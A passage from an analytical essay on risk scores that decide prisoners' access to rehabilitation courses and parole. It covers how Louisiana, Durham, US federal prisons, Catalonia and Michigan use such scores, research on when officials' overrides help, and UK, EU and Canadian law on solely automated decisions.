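The rule may also give prisoners less reason to take courses. Alexander, who dictated his answers to the reporters through another prisoner, said that people had lost hope of reducing their time and turned to drugs and violence. This is one man's account, but a prisoner with a moderate rating gains nothing towards parole by completing a course.

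### Louisiana in 2026

The legislature has softened parts of the wider crackdown without any reported change to the score rule. In April 2026 it passed a bill that takes 90 days off the sentence of a prisoner who earns an associate's degree. Webster and Maldonado (2026) report in *Louisiana’s tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more* that corrections officials had asked a Democratic representative to sponsor it. A second bill restored medical parole for severely ill prisoners as an exception to the abolition of parole. Eligibility for someone in Alexander's condition would depend on the medical criteria and on whether the risk rule still applies to him.

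Money may partly explain these changes. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the number of state prisoners rose by about 8% in Landry's first two years, and that the legislature approved a corrections budget of $816.8 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Parole supervision costs about $2,200 a year per person, compared with about $37,000 for a prison place.

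The state has also created a separate parole panel for prisoners facing deportation. ProPublica reports that eligible prisoners must have a federal deportation notice and no convictions for sexual offences or the more serious violent offences. Officials had identified about 390 people who might qualify. Louisiana can therefore reopen a route to release for a group when it has a policy reason to, but it has not done so for people who think their scores are wrong.

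### Systems that kept some discretion

Durham police, in north-east England, used a score for something closer to course eligibility. Their Checkpoint scheme offers some people under arrest a four-month contract to work on the causes of their offending, and those who keep to it avoid prosecution. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) helped custody officers to decide whom to consider. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, describe how it combined 509 decision trees and 34 pieces of information, mostly about past offending. It put people in one of three groups:

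- high risk, if it predicted a serious new offence within two years
- moderate risk, if it predicted only a less serious one
- low risk, if it predicted none.

Only the moderate group could join Checkpoint, so a person could miss out by scoring too high or too low. The developers made HART cautious because they thought it worse to underestimate a dangerous person than to overestimate a harmless one. That is sensible for public protection, but it could place someone who belonged in the moderate group in the high group and so exclude them from the scheme. The custody officer could disagree with the forecast. According to the campaign group Fair Trials, Durham later stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and properly overseen.

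Federal prisons in the United States use a risk score called PATTERN, which the Justice Department introduced under the First Step Act of 2018. The Act requires prisons to offer every prisoner the chance to take part in courses or other productive activities. Many prisoners earn time credits for doing so, normally 10 days for every 30 days of participation, which they can use to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. To use the credits, prisoners generally need a minimum or low risk rating from PATTERN, but they can lower their scores by completing courses and staying out of trouble.

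The Act also lets a prisoner with a high score ask the warden to approve a transfer to a halfway house or home confinement. The warden must find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk and is unlikely to reoffend. Alexander could have tried to make that case. But individual petitions are a poor way to find errors that affect many people at once. Johnson (2022), in *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that about 14,000 federal prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category.

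Michigan may offer another test. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start piloting a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The system, which Michigan developed with the nonprofit Recidiviz, helps set prisoners' security levels. People at lower levels can get more access to vocational training and higher education, so a forecast of violence in prison could affect who gets onto a course even if no course has a minimum score.

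Michigan's new system will use data that staff can analyse continuously, not just at scheduled reviews. This might avoid OASys's problem with outdated answers, but a prisoner could also lose access to a class partway through it. Michigan expects the system's predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but has not explained how it calculated that figure. It also has not announced whether staff will be able to override the classification.

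| System | What the score affects | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, since August 2024 | Whether a prisoner can get parole | Board members, but only to refuse |
| HART | Whether a suspect could join Checkpoint | The custody officer |
| PATTERN | Whether a prisoner can use his time credits | The warden, for some transfers |
| Michigan pilot | Security level, and through it some courses | Not announced |

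### What happens when officials override a score

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a usually accurate formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury is a rare and decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account. The value of letting officials overrule a risk score depends on whether they can tell such facts from ordinary details that happen to worry them.

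Most studies of reoffending tools suggest that staff often cannot improve a score's accuracy by overruling it. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *The predictive validity of a general risk/needs assessment inventory on sexual offender recidivism*, examined 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences and 24,545 others in Ontario. Staff there could change the risk level that a structured questionnaire produced. They did so more often for people convicted of sexual offences, usually to raise the level, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, also found that overrides reduced accuracy among 3,646 people in Quebec.

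The pattern is similar elsewhere. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that American federal probation officers overrode about one classification in ten. Nearly all of these overrides raised the risk level, and they made the classifications less accurate. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's (2009) large meta-analysis of risk assessments for sexual offending found three studies that compared scores before and after professionals adjusted them, and the adjustments made the predictions worse in all three.

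These studies share the weakness of checking overrides against later reconvictions, when an officer may have raised someone's level because a new offence would be very serious, even if it was unlikely. Agencies sometimes require this for sexual offences. A higher level also usually brings closer supervision, and if that prevents an offence, the override will look like a mistake. The evidence therefore shows fairly well that overrides make forecasts of reconviction less accurate, but it is less conclusive on whether they lead to worse decisions.

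Officers have more reason to fear blame for underestimating a person who later does something terrible than for overestimating one who does not, which gives them a reason to raise scores. This caution works against the offender in decisions about supervision or release, but it could help him get onto a course with a minimum score, as a higher rating for risk of serious harm would have helped Aaron. If officers overrode course refusals as they override supervision levels, they might admit too many people rather than too few.

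Louisiana, whose board can depart from a score only to refuse parole, allows just the kind of override with the worst record.

Officials also differ widely in how well they override scores, which averages don't show. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's advice on bail. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events. A service that gives every official the same power to override will therefore get some useful overrides, but mostly bad ones.

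### People who follow the score, and people who ignore it

Catalonia lets prison staff change a RisCanvi rating, but they did so in only 3.2% of cases, according to *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates get parole* (AlgorithmWatch, 2021).

RisCanvi is too inaccurate for a rate that low to be reassuring. It missed most of the reoffenders among people released in 2019, and an outside audit that Singh and Castillo cite found that its false positive rates differed considerably between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Staff may lack the time or confidence to challenge its ratings, and they may also have no information showing which ones are wrong.

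In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested how people use a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants read about people leaving prison and predicted whether each person would return for a new crime within two years. Some participants came from a crowdsourcing website, and others were students and practitioners of criminology, social work or data science. The study also included professionals who used RisCanvi at work.

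The algorithm's support made predictions more accurate in every group, but the gains were statistically significant only among participants with relevant training, not among crowd workers. In focus groups, professionals said they would not expect to use a fully automated system. They thought the algorithm was valuable for training, making assessments more uniform and checking difficult cases.

This is good evidence that a score can improve a person's decisions. It does not show whether a reviewer improves on the score alone, which a service would need to know before paying for reviewers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and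 to worsen results when the AI was better.

Pennsylvania had the opposite problem from Catalonia. In 2020 it gave judges a sentencing score from 0 to 18, based on facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and several probation officers and sentencing officials, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the score, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The state sentencing commission also found, in an early analysis, that the score had no effect on sentences.

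Distrust of algorithms does not seem to have been the main reason, because even strong supporters of risk scores disliked this one. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed so much from the tool that judges no longer saw a risk level. When a person's score was low or high, judges saw a box suggesting that they seek additional information, usually a pre-sentence report. For everyone else, the box read "NA". Some counties already ordered such a report in most cases, and many judges had learned little about the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and she thinks they probably knew more about risk scores than most judges.

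Officials can also follow a score for some people and ignore it for others. In Kentucky, as Pruss recounts, judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was Black, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But the Virginia judges also gave young people shorter sentences than they would have if they had followed a tool strictly. And staff screening reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania reduced a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations by looking at each case as a whole.

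A service therefore cannot predict the effect of human review just from knowing that officials may depart from the score. Under that same written rule, officials in Catalonia almost always agreed with the score, Pennsylvania's courts were indifferent to it, and officials in Kentucky used it selectively.

### The case for automation

The best argument for leaving officials out is that their decisions vary for reasons unrelated to the prisoner. In Louisiana, which parole board members hear a case depends on chance. Two of Governor Landry's appointees have voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the board's chair has done so at nearly twice that rate. A single vote can block a release, so whether a prisoner is released can depend on who hears the case. Natasha Du Rose describes the same problem in Britain in the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (December 2026). Progress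 through prison, parole and probation there can depend on individual decisions and opportunities, and she calls for more consistency and transparency.

A formula removes that element of chance. Rhett Covington, a Louisiana corrections official who had been a parole officer for 15 years, told LSU that before TIGER his department had "nothing but our experience and the biases that came along with that". The Kentucky judges illustrate what he meant. If officials use their discretion mainly to refuse leniency to Black people, taking that discretion away could make the system fairer.

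Speed is a weaker argument, at least for courses. Software can compare 47 with 50 instantly, but a probation officer still has to spend hours collecting the facts. Automating the final step would save only the few minutes she spends thinking about the result, and that thinking may be the most useful part of the process.

Finally, an exception for Ryan makes another prisoner wait, and that prisoner has nobody there to argue for him. A strict rule protects him from officials who favour people they know and like.

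### The case for review

A reviewer can use facts that the formula leaves out. Alexander's near-blindness and his wheelchair are almost a literal version of Meehl's broken leg. A reasonable board would want to ask how they affected his risk, even though they would not make every drug offence impossible. Ryan's recent drug problem is a less dramatic example. It may raise his chance of reoffending, but a course or treatment might also address it.

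The further a person's score is from the threshold, the stronger the fact needed to justify an exception. Suppose places go to the people most likely to reoffend and the scores are accurate on average. To justify giving Ryan a place ahead of someone with a score of 50%, his offender manager needs information that raises her estimate by only three points. For a man with a score of 20%, it would have to raise her estimate by 30 points. Small, ordinary facts can justify an exception for a near miss. A large departure from the score needs nearly decisive evidence, and studies of overrides suggest that officials often think they have such evidence when they don't.

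An offender manager who reviews the score can also consider whether the course would suit Ryan, whether he is ready for it and whether another prison could offer something better. A reoffending score does not measure any of these. Even if she predicted reoffending less accurately than the formula, she could still improve the decision by matching people to courses, although the override studies did not test this.

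A person who decides can give reasons and take responsibility for them. Alexander told the reporters that prisoners had no idea how the scores worked, and that officials had told him he could do nothing to change his. Keith Jones, a former parole board member, asked, "Why have a parole board?" Even if the board is no more accurate than TIGER, a prisoner it refuses can learn what worried its members and work on it before he applies again, whereas Alexander cannot change the fact that he broke a curfew decades ago.

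This second argument depends on the quality of the reasons officials give. A reviewer who writes "score below threshold" has signed the decision without explaining it. In another article in the same issue of Probation Quarterly, on automated alerts for probation staff, Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus argue that records should capture the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe. He would make agencies show that the oversight works before they rely on it.

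### Which kinds of review are worth having

Checking the data has the best support. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania while a technical fault was giving them some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even though nobody had told them about the fault, because they could see other information about the family that did not fit. An offender manager who knows Carl could similarly notice a missing conviction or an assessment made before his circumstances got much worse. She would need to compare the inputs with what she knows, which is easier than producing a better forecast.

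Review of near misses is also reasonable, as long as the official has to name a specific fact that the score leaves out. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from the arithmetic of small differences, the finding that equally accurate models disagree mostly about people near the threshold, and the bail judges who did well by using relevant extra information. No trial seems to have tested it for course eligibility. The Effective Proposal Framework's override already works roughly like this, except that the practitioner has to look for the refused course herself.

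The evidence gives much less support for letting officials adjust risk levels in general. They mostly use this power to raise levels, and their changes usually make predictions worse. The evidence doesn't support having every result routinely signed off by someone who lacks the time or information to disagree. This costs money without changing the outcome for people who are refused a course.

Services could also learn which officials make good exceptions. Researchers studying bail compared each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have done, and found that a minority of judges did consistently well. A prison service could record every exception, the fact that justified it and what happened afterwards. Most offender managers would make too few exceptions to be judged individually with confidence, but the service could pool the records to learn which reasons tend to be right. If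 recent drug use proved a good reason for admitting people with scores of 47%, the service could write it into the rule, and Ryan would no longer need an exception.

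## Legal limits on refusing a course by software alone

Being refused a course can keep some prisoners in prison longer. People serving life and other indeterminate sentences in England and Wales stay in custody until the Parole Board is satisfied that the public no longer needs protection from them, and completed courses are among the main evidence that someone has changed. *Interventions Guidance 2024 External version* (2024), written for parole panels, lists what they need to know about a prisoner, including his progress and which courses he might be eligible for.

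Courses are not a formal condition of release, and the government relies on this when prisoners sue. In *Ahmad Shah, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (National Archives), the justice secretary argued that a prisoner with no suitable course for his offence could still show a lower risk in other ways. Shah withdrew the claim. In *Dean Dobson, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (National Archives), a prisoner received an official letter listing courses that might help him, with a warning that some had entry requirements and that nobody could guarantee him a place.

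The courts have allowed officials to count against a prisoner the fact that he has not taken a course, if they also consider other factors. In *Osborne, Regina (on The Application of) v HM Prison Littlehey* (2010), a man convicted of a sexual offence maintained his innocence, which made him ineligible for the relevant courses. The governor refused to move him to the lowest security category. The court accepted that his inability to take a course was important, but he lost because the governor had also considered other factors, which software that only compares a score with a threshold does not do.

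Ryan has less at stake. The law normally fixes the release date for a burglary sentence like his, so refusing him a course would deny him its help and perhaps some privileges, but probably would not delay his release.

### The duty to offer a real opportunity for rehabilitation

The leading case is *James, Wells and Lee v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2012. The three men were serving imprisonment for public protection (IPP), an indeterminate sentence that English courts began to impose in 2005. An IPP prisoner served a minimum term, called the tariff, as punishment, and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board thought he was safe to release. Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases in 2012, but some people are still serving it.

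Wells had a tariff of 12 months. According to the judgment, published in full by lagen.nu, staff recommended several courses for him in March 2006, but his local prison ran none of them. His tariff ended in September 2006. In May 2007, the Parole Board refused to release him because he had no way of showing that his risk had fallen, and remarked that it was not there to make up for the prison service's deficiencies. In March 2008, staff at the same prison recommended the same courses, which were still unavailable there. He moved to a suitable prison 21 months after his tariff had ended, and finished three courses in about eight months.

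The court found that the United Kingdom had breached all three men's right to liberty under Article 5(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that when a state detains someone only because of the danger he poses, it must give him a real opportunity for rehabilitation. The men's detention was arbitrary from the end of their tariffs until the authorities took steps to get them onto courses. A later five-month delay in Lee's case was also arbitrary.

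The duty does not give prisoners a right to immediate access to every course they need, and a shortage of money can excuse some delay if it is reasonable in the circumstances. It did not excuse the delay in this case because the government had created a large new group of prisoners who needed courses without planning to provide them. The justice secretary had already conceded in the English courts that it would be irrational to make release depend on a course without making reasonable provision for it.

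In *Kaiyam* (2014), the UK Supreme Court read the duty more broadly than the European court, holding that it applied throughout an indeterminate sentence, including the tariff. The court thought damages appropriate for two prisoners who had waited unreasonably long, according to *Supreme Court reverses Kaiyam in case of Brown v Parole Board* (2017), a note by the barristers' chambers No5. In *Brown v The Parole Board for Scotland, The Scottish Ministers and another* (2017), the court unanimously abandoned its broader reading and adopted the European court's.

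Hutcheon (2017), in *Case Comment*, explains how the duty narrowed. It begins only when the tariff ends, and the prisoner must show that his detention has become arbitrary, which is harder than showing that the prison acted unreasonably. The prison may meet the duty even if it never offered the courses that the justice secretary had suggested before the next parole review. The judges expected breaches to be rare.

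*Brown* also widened the duty to cover people serving extended sentences who are held in prison during their licence period. These sentences consist of a fixed term in custody and a further period on licence, during which the authorities can recall the person to prison. Brown himself lost because the prison had offered him courses and planning meetings, and the judges blamed his misconduct for his lack of progress.

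| Person refused a course | Does the Article 5 duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Life or IPP prisoner before the tariff ends | No |
| Life or IPP prisoner after the tariff ends | Yes |
| Extended-sentence prisoner held during the extension period | Yes |
| Fixed-term prisoner, such as Ryan | No |
| Person on probation, such as Carl | No, because he is not in detention |

A score could still cause a breach for prisoners the duty covers. For example, an IPP prisoner long past his tariff might have an OGRS score that has dropped to 44% because he is now in his fifties. He may be too low-risk for the course on every measure, while the parole panel still wants evidence that he has dealt with the causes of a serious assault. Refusing him would probably be lawful if the prison offered something else, such as individual work with a psychologist. If the software refused him every year and nobody offered an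 alternative, he would be in much the same position as Wells.

A prisoner who wins is still not released. The UK Supreme Court noted that when a Dutch man had waited too long for a place in a secure clinic, the European court awarded him a modest sum for his frustration and anxiety but did not treat him as entitled to release. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, may be a more useful remedy. Wells and Lee both moved to suitable prisons shortly after they started such claims.

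### The UK test for a solely automated decision

Data protection law covers many more people than Article 5 because it applies whether or not someone is in custody. It has recently become more permissive. *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), which covers police, prisons and similar bodies, barred an organisation from taking a significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The original *Data Protection Act 2018* also required the organisation to tell the person in writing.

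The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced those rules and their equivalents in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law. Ministers' powers to make regulations began on 19 June 2025, and the rest of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change to the general rules as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the change is not retroactive.

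The two sets of rules are now similar, but they differ in some ways that matter for courses. The law enforcement rules are in the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*.

| | General processing (UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D) | Law enforcement processing (2018 Act, sections 50A–50D) |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision | Has a legal or similarly significant effect | Has an adverse legal or similarly significant adverse effect |
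| Solely automated | No meaningful human involvement | The same |
| Sensitive data | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest plus either a contract or legal authority | Needs explicit consent or legal authority |
| Safeguards | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | The same |
| Exemption from the safeguards | None in these articles | For listed reasons, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable |

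In law enforcement, these rules cover only decisions with adverse effects, such as refusing someone a course. Software could therefore admit people automatically without triggering the rules.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the general rules in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful if the person

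- reviews the decision at a point when it can still affect the outcome
- is able to influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand how the system works and where it fails
- takes account of the relevant data.

The reviewer has to do this in every case, so checking a sample is not enough. Typing in the data does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone applies it to a particular person. On this view, neither the officer who completed Ryan's OASys assessment nor the team that set the threshold took part in refusing him.

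Both statutes also require anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates a person or predicts something about them. Reoffending scores are a direct form of profiling, so an official who relies on one has to do more to show that she really made the decision herself.

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. Organisations may well need it, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that they were applying the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, on what does or does not count as meaningful. The government, which runs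 the prisons, could therefore decide that a particular kind of sign-off is good enough.

### Whether a threshold makes a decision

A prison service might argue that software applying a 50% threshold makes no decision, because people chose the threshold. The ICO's draft gives this argument some support by distinguishing an automated decision from a simple rule that a human set in advance. For example, when a shop lists the payment cards it accepts, software that rejects an unlisted card is only carrying out a decision that somebody at the shop has already made.

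The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, ratings and payments, and then allows or blocks a lease. That is a decision, because the result depends on an evaluation of the person. A course threshold is a simple rule, but it is applied to a score from a formula that estimates how Ryan will behave, so his case looks much more like the tenant's. The argument about preset rules would be stronger for a condition such as having at least six months left to serve.

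### Whether refusing a course is significant

The ICO's draft treats refusing access to a public service as a legal effect, and also mentions effects on education and other opportunities. A life prisoner past his tariff has a strong case that being refused a course has such an effect, since the course may affect when he is released.

Ryan's case is weaker. He has no legal right to the course, his release does not depend on it, and the best evidence suggests it would lower his chance of reoffending by only a few percentage points. But a new conviction would probably mean another prison sentence, and a reduction of a few points is worthwhile when the starting risk is 47%. A court could reasonably decide for or against him. The ICO advises organisations that cannot reliably tell who would be significantly affected to give everyone the safeguards. A prison running one course for both lifers and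 burglars would do well to follow that advice.

### Which rules cover course places

The law enforcement rules apply only when a "competent authority" uses data for a law enforcement purpose. Competent authorities include government departments and therefore HMPPS. The statutory purposes include preventing crime and carrying out criminal penalties. ICO's *Guide to Law Enforcement Processing* (2019) gives staff management as an example of work that falls outside these rules, even when a competent authority does it.

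Accredited programmes fit that description well. On probation, a course is often part of the sentence a court has imposed. In prison it is usually voluntary, but HMPPS selects people by their risk of reoffending and runs the course to reduce that risk. HMPPS could not easily justify the threshold as a way of preventing crime and then deny using the score for that purpose.

The general rules arguably apply because a course is also a form of education or psychological help. This argument is more convincing for a literacy class, or for drug treatment that the health service provides. The general rules would also normally cover a charity that uses a score to choose whom to mentor, unless it was exercising public powers. No court seems to have decided which rules apply to accredited programmes, but the law enforcement rules fit them better.

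The difference affects how much guidance is available. The ICO's new draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers only the general rules, although the wording on human involvement is nearly identical in the law enforcement rules. The ICO's older law enforcement guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, is under review. Under that guidance, someone with the authority to change the decision should carry out a careful analysis of it and all the available data, "rather than just a token review". The ICO also said there that law enforcement bodies rarely took adverse decisions by automated means alone.

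The law enforcement rules also contain the exemption from safeguards. HMPPS could withhold information from Ryan and deny him the chance to make representations if this was necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention of crime or "the execution of criminal penalties". The quoted phrase could cover almost everything a prison does, but the exemption must be necessary for the reason given. The ministry might argue, as it did over the OASys manual, that prisoners could game the criteria, but this argument is weak when Ryan cannot change his score.

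If HMPPS used the exemption, it would have to reconsider the refusal with meaningful human involvement. Oddly, a prisoner under the exemption would get a human review without asking, while one with the full safeguards may have to request it. The review must take place "as soon as reasonably practicable", which matters because a review in two months would be no use to a prisoner whose course starts in three weeks. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a law firm's commentary, advises organisations to watch for guidance and court rulings on what the phrase means.

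### Sensitive data and the choice of score

Ryan's strongest protection may be the rule on sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and sex life. Software alone cannot make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law requires or authorises the decision.

OGRS uses nothing on the list of sensitive data, but OVP uses answers about psychiatric treatment, and the PNI includes a score for sexual interests. Under the Building Choices rules, a person fails the risk test only if he falls short on every measure, including OVP, and the need test is based on the PNI. Nearly every automated refusal would therefore depend partly on sensitive data.

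Under the February 2025 rules, by contrast, an OGRS score below 50% was enough to exclude someone outside the domestic abuse and sexual offence groups. Software could apply that rule without using health information, so it is easier to automate lawfully, even though it is cruder and ignores what staff know about a person's circumstances.

HMPPS is unlikely to be able to rely on consent, which would have to cover all the personal data behind the decision. A prisoner who needs the course to make progress is also hardly free to refuse. HMPPS would then need legal authority. It could argue that its broad statutory powers to run prisons and provide probation services authorise whatever method it uses to allocate places. The opposing argument is that a general power to run courses does not authorise refusing people by software, and that reading the power so broadly would leave the restriction with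 almost no effect on public bodies. The narrower reading seems better, but the courts have not yet decided the question in this setting.

### European Union law

The European Union has kept the stricter approach that the UK has dropped. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the general restriction in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR and connects it with an €825 million fine for Uber. Prisons mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

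Article 11 does not specify how much an official must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a similar question under the GDPR in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

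The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender refused a loan in almost every case where the score was low. The court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the agency would owe people no explanation and the lender would not have the information to give one.

The same reasoning could apply to prisons. Catalan staff rarely change a RisCanvi rating, so a prisoner there could argue that the rating is the real decision, even if staff formally make it. But staff consider the rating alongside other evidence, and they may agree with it without relying on it. The court would also have to extend a ruling about loans to a differently worded directive. In the UK, judges may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The ruling would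 help Ryan most if staff sign-off were only nominal.

The EU's AI Act regulates the tools themselves. As Singh and Castillo explain, it classes reoffending assessment as a high-risk use, so systems that do this must be appropriately accurate and robust. Providers must also design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output. A score that nobody may overrule would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, although the Act does not require a person to approve every result.

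A separate provision, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A reoffending score for a convicted person is based largely on such facts, but a service that removes the human assessor loses the clearest argument that the exemption applies.

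The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Older tools may have even longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

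The Act may not cover some scores at all. RisCanvi uses logistic regression, as OGRS does, and European Commission guidance from February 2025 suggested that some long-established statistical methods of this kind fall outside the definition of AI. Singh and Castillo, however, treat the Act as relevant to RisCanvi. If the narrower view is right, a prison could avoid the Act's duties by using a simpler formula, even though the person refused a course would be no better off.

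### Fettering, fairness and equality

English public law also restricts rigid rules, whether an official or a computer applies them. A public body with discretion may adopt a policy but must not "fetter" its discretion by refusing to consider exceptions.

The classic case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), involved a numerical threshold. The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, but only because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. HMPPS may likewise have a threshold of 50%, which Ryan's 47% falls below, but if its software has no way of considering his drug problem, HMPPS does not meet that condition.

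This is probably the best argument against the fourth arrangement, and it does not depend on whether a course is "significant". HMPPS's criteria are policy, and no Act of Parliament sets the threshold. The argument would fail in Louisiana, where the legislature made the low-risk rating a condition of parole and left the board no discretion to fetter, and it would fail here if Parliament did the same for courses.

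British judges also give prisons considerable discretion. Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* reports on a prisoner in Northern Ireland who challenged a refusal to let him out for counselling. The judge held that the prison service had not fettered its discretion, but had chosen a policy for rational reasons, drawing on its experience. HMPPS could make the same argument for how it rations scarce places, and a court would be reluctant to tell it where to set the threshold. But HMPPS would still need some way to hear an exceptional case.

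Under the common law duty to act fairly, the more a decision affects someone's liberty or prospects, the more they are entitled to know and say about it. A prisoner serving a life sentence who is refused the one course his parole panel has asked about can expect more information and more opportunity to respond than a prisoner refused an optional workshop.

The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its trials of facial recognition. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, so it could not rely on the absence of evidence of bias. The Ministry of Justice is in a stronger position because it has published the accuracy of its scores by ethnicity, sex and age. Those figures do not measure how the thresholds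 affect each group's access to courses, so HMPPS would need to examine that separately.

A threshold may also amount to indirect discrimination if it puts a group at a particular disadvantage and HMPPS cannot show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The OGRS threshold may disadvantage women. HMPPS would reply that the same threshold selects people with the same risk. That is a reasonable defence, but it would be weaker if the threshold reflected only a temporary shortage of staff.

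OGRS raises a more awkward problem because it uses gender to calculate the score. A man and a woman with identical ages and records can get different scores, so he might be admitted and she refused. If her sex is the reason, this looks like direct discrimination, which the Act does not usually allow a public body to justify. The ministry could argue that men and women with the same record reoffend at different rates, and so are not in comparable situations. Without gender, the score would be less accurate and would tend to overestimate women's risk. English courts do not seem to have ruled on this.

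Disabled prisoners can ask for reasonable adjustments, and Hutcheon thought that Article 5 might eventually help those who struggle to progress because a prison has not accommodated their needs. An automated eligibility check would have to allow for requests for adjustments.

### Tools unproven for a minority group

The central question in *Ewert v Canada* (2018) was whether Canada's correctional service had done enough to find out if its assessment tools worked for all prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The tools' developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody knew whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

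A Canadian statute requires the correctional service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers test scores as well as facts in a file, rejecting the government's argument that it covered only the facts. The service breached the statute because it had known of concerns about the tests since 2000 and kept using them without investigating.

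Ewert's statutory claim succeeded without proof that the tools were biased, because the service had not done the research to check. His constitutional claims failed for lack of that proof. The judges were also concerned that an inflated score could harm rehabilitation by keeping Indigenous prisoners in higher security and reducing their access to programmes.

The court declared that the service had broken the law but did not order it to stop using the tools. To keep using them, the service would have to find out how much their accuracy varied between cultures, and it might then have to change or abandon them.

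A similar argument could be made in the UK, where personal data used for law enforcement must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A lawyer could use this rule to challenge a PNI total based on answers from three years ago. It is less clear that a correctly calculated score is "inaccurate" because the formula performs poorly for a group. The ministry's regular revalidations would also distinguish its case from that of the Canadian service, except for groups too small to test.

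### Scores in American courts

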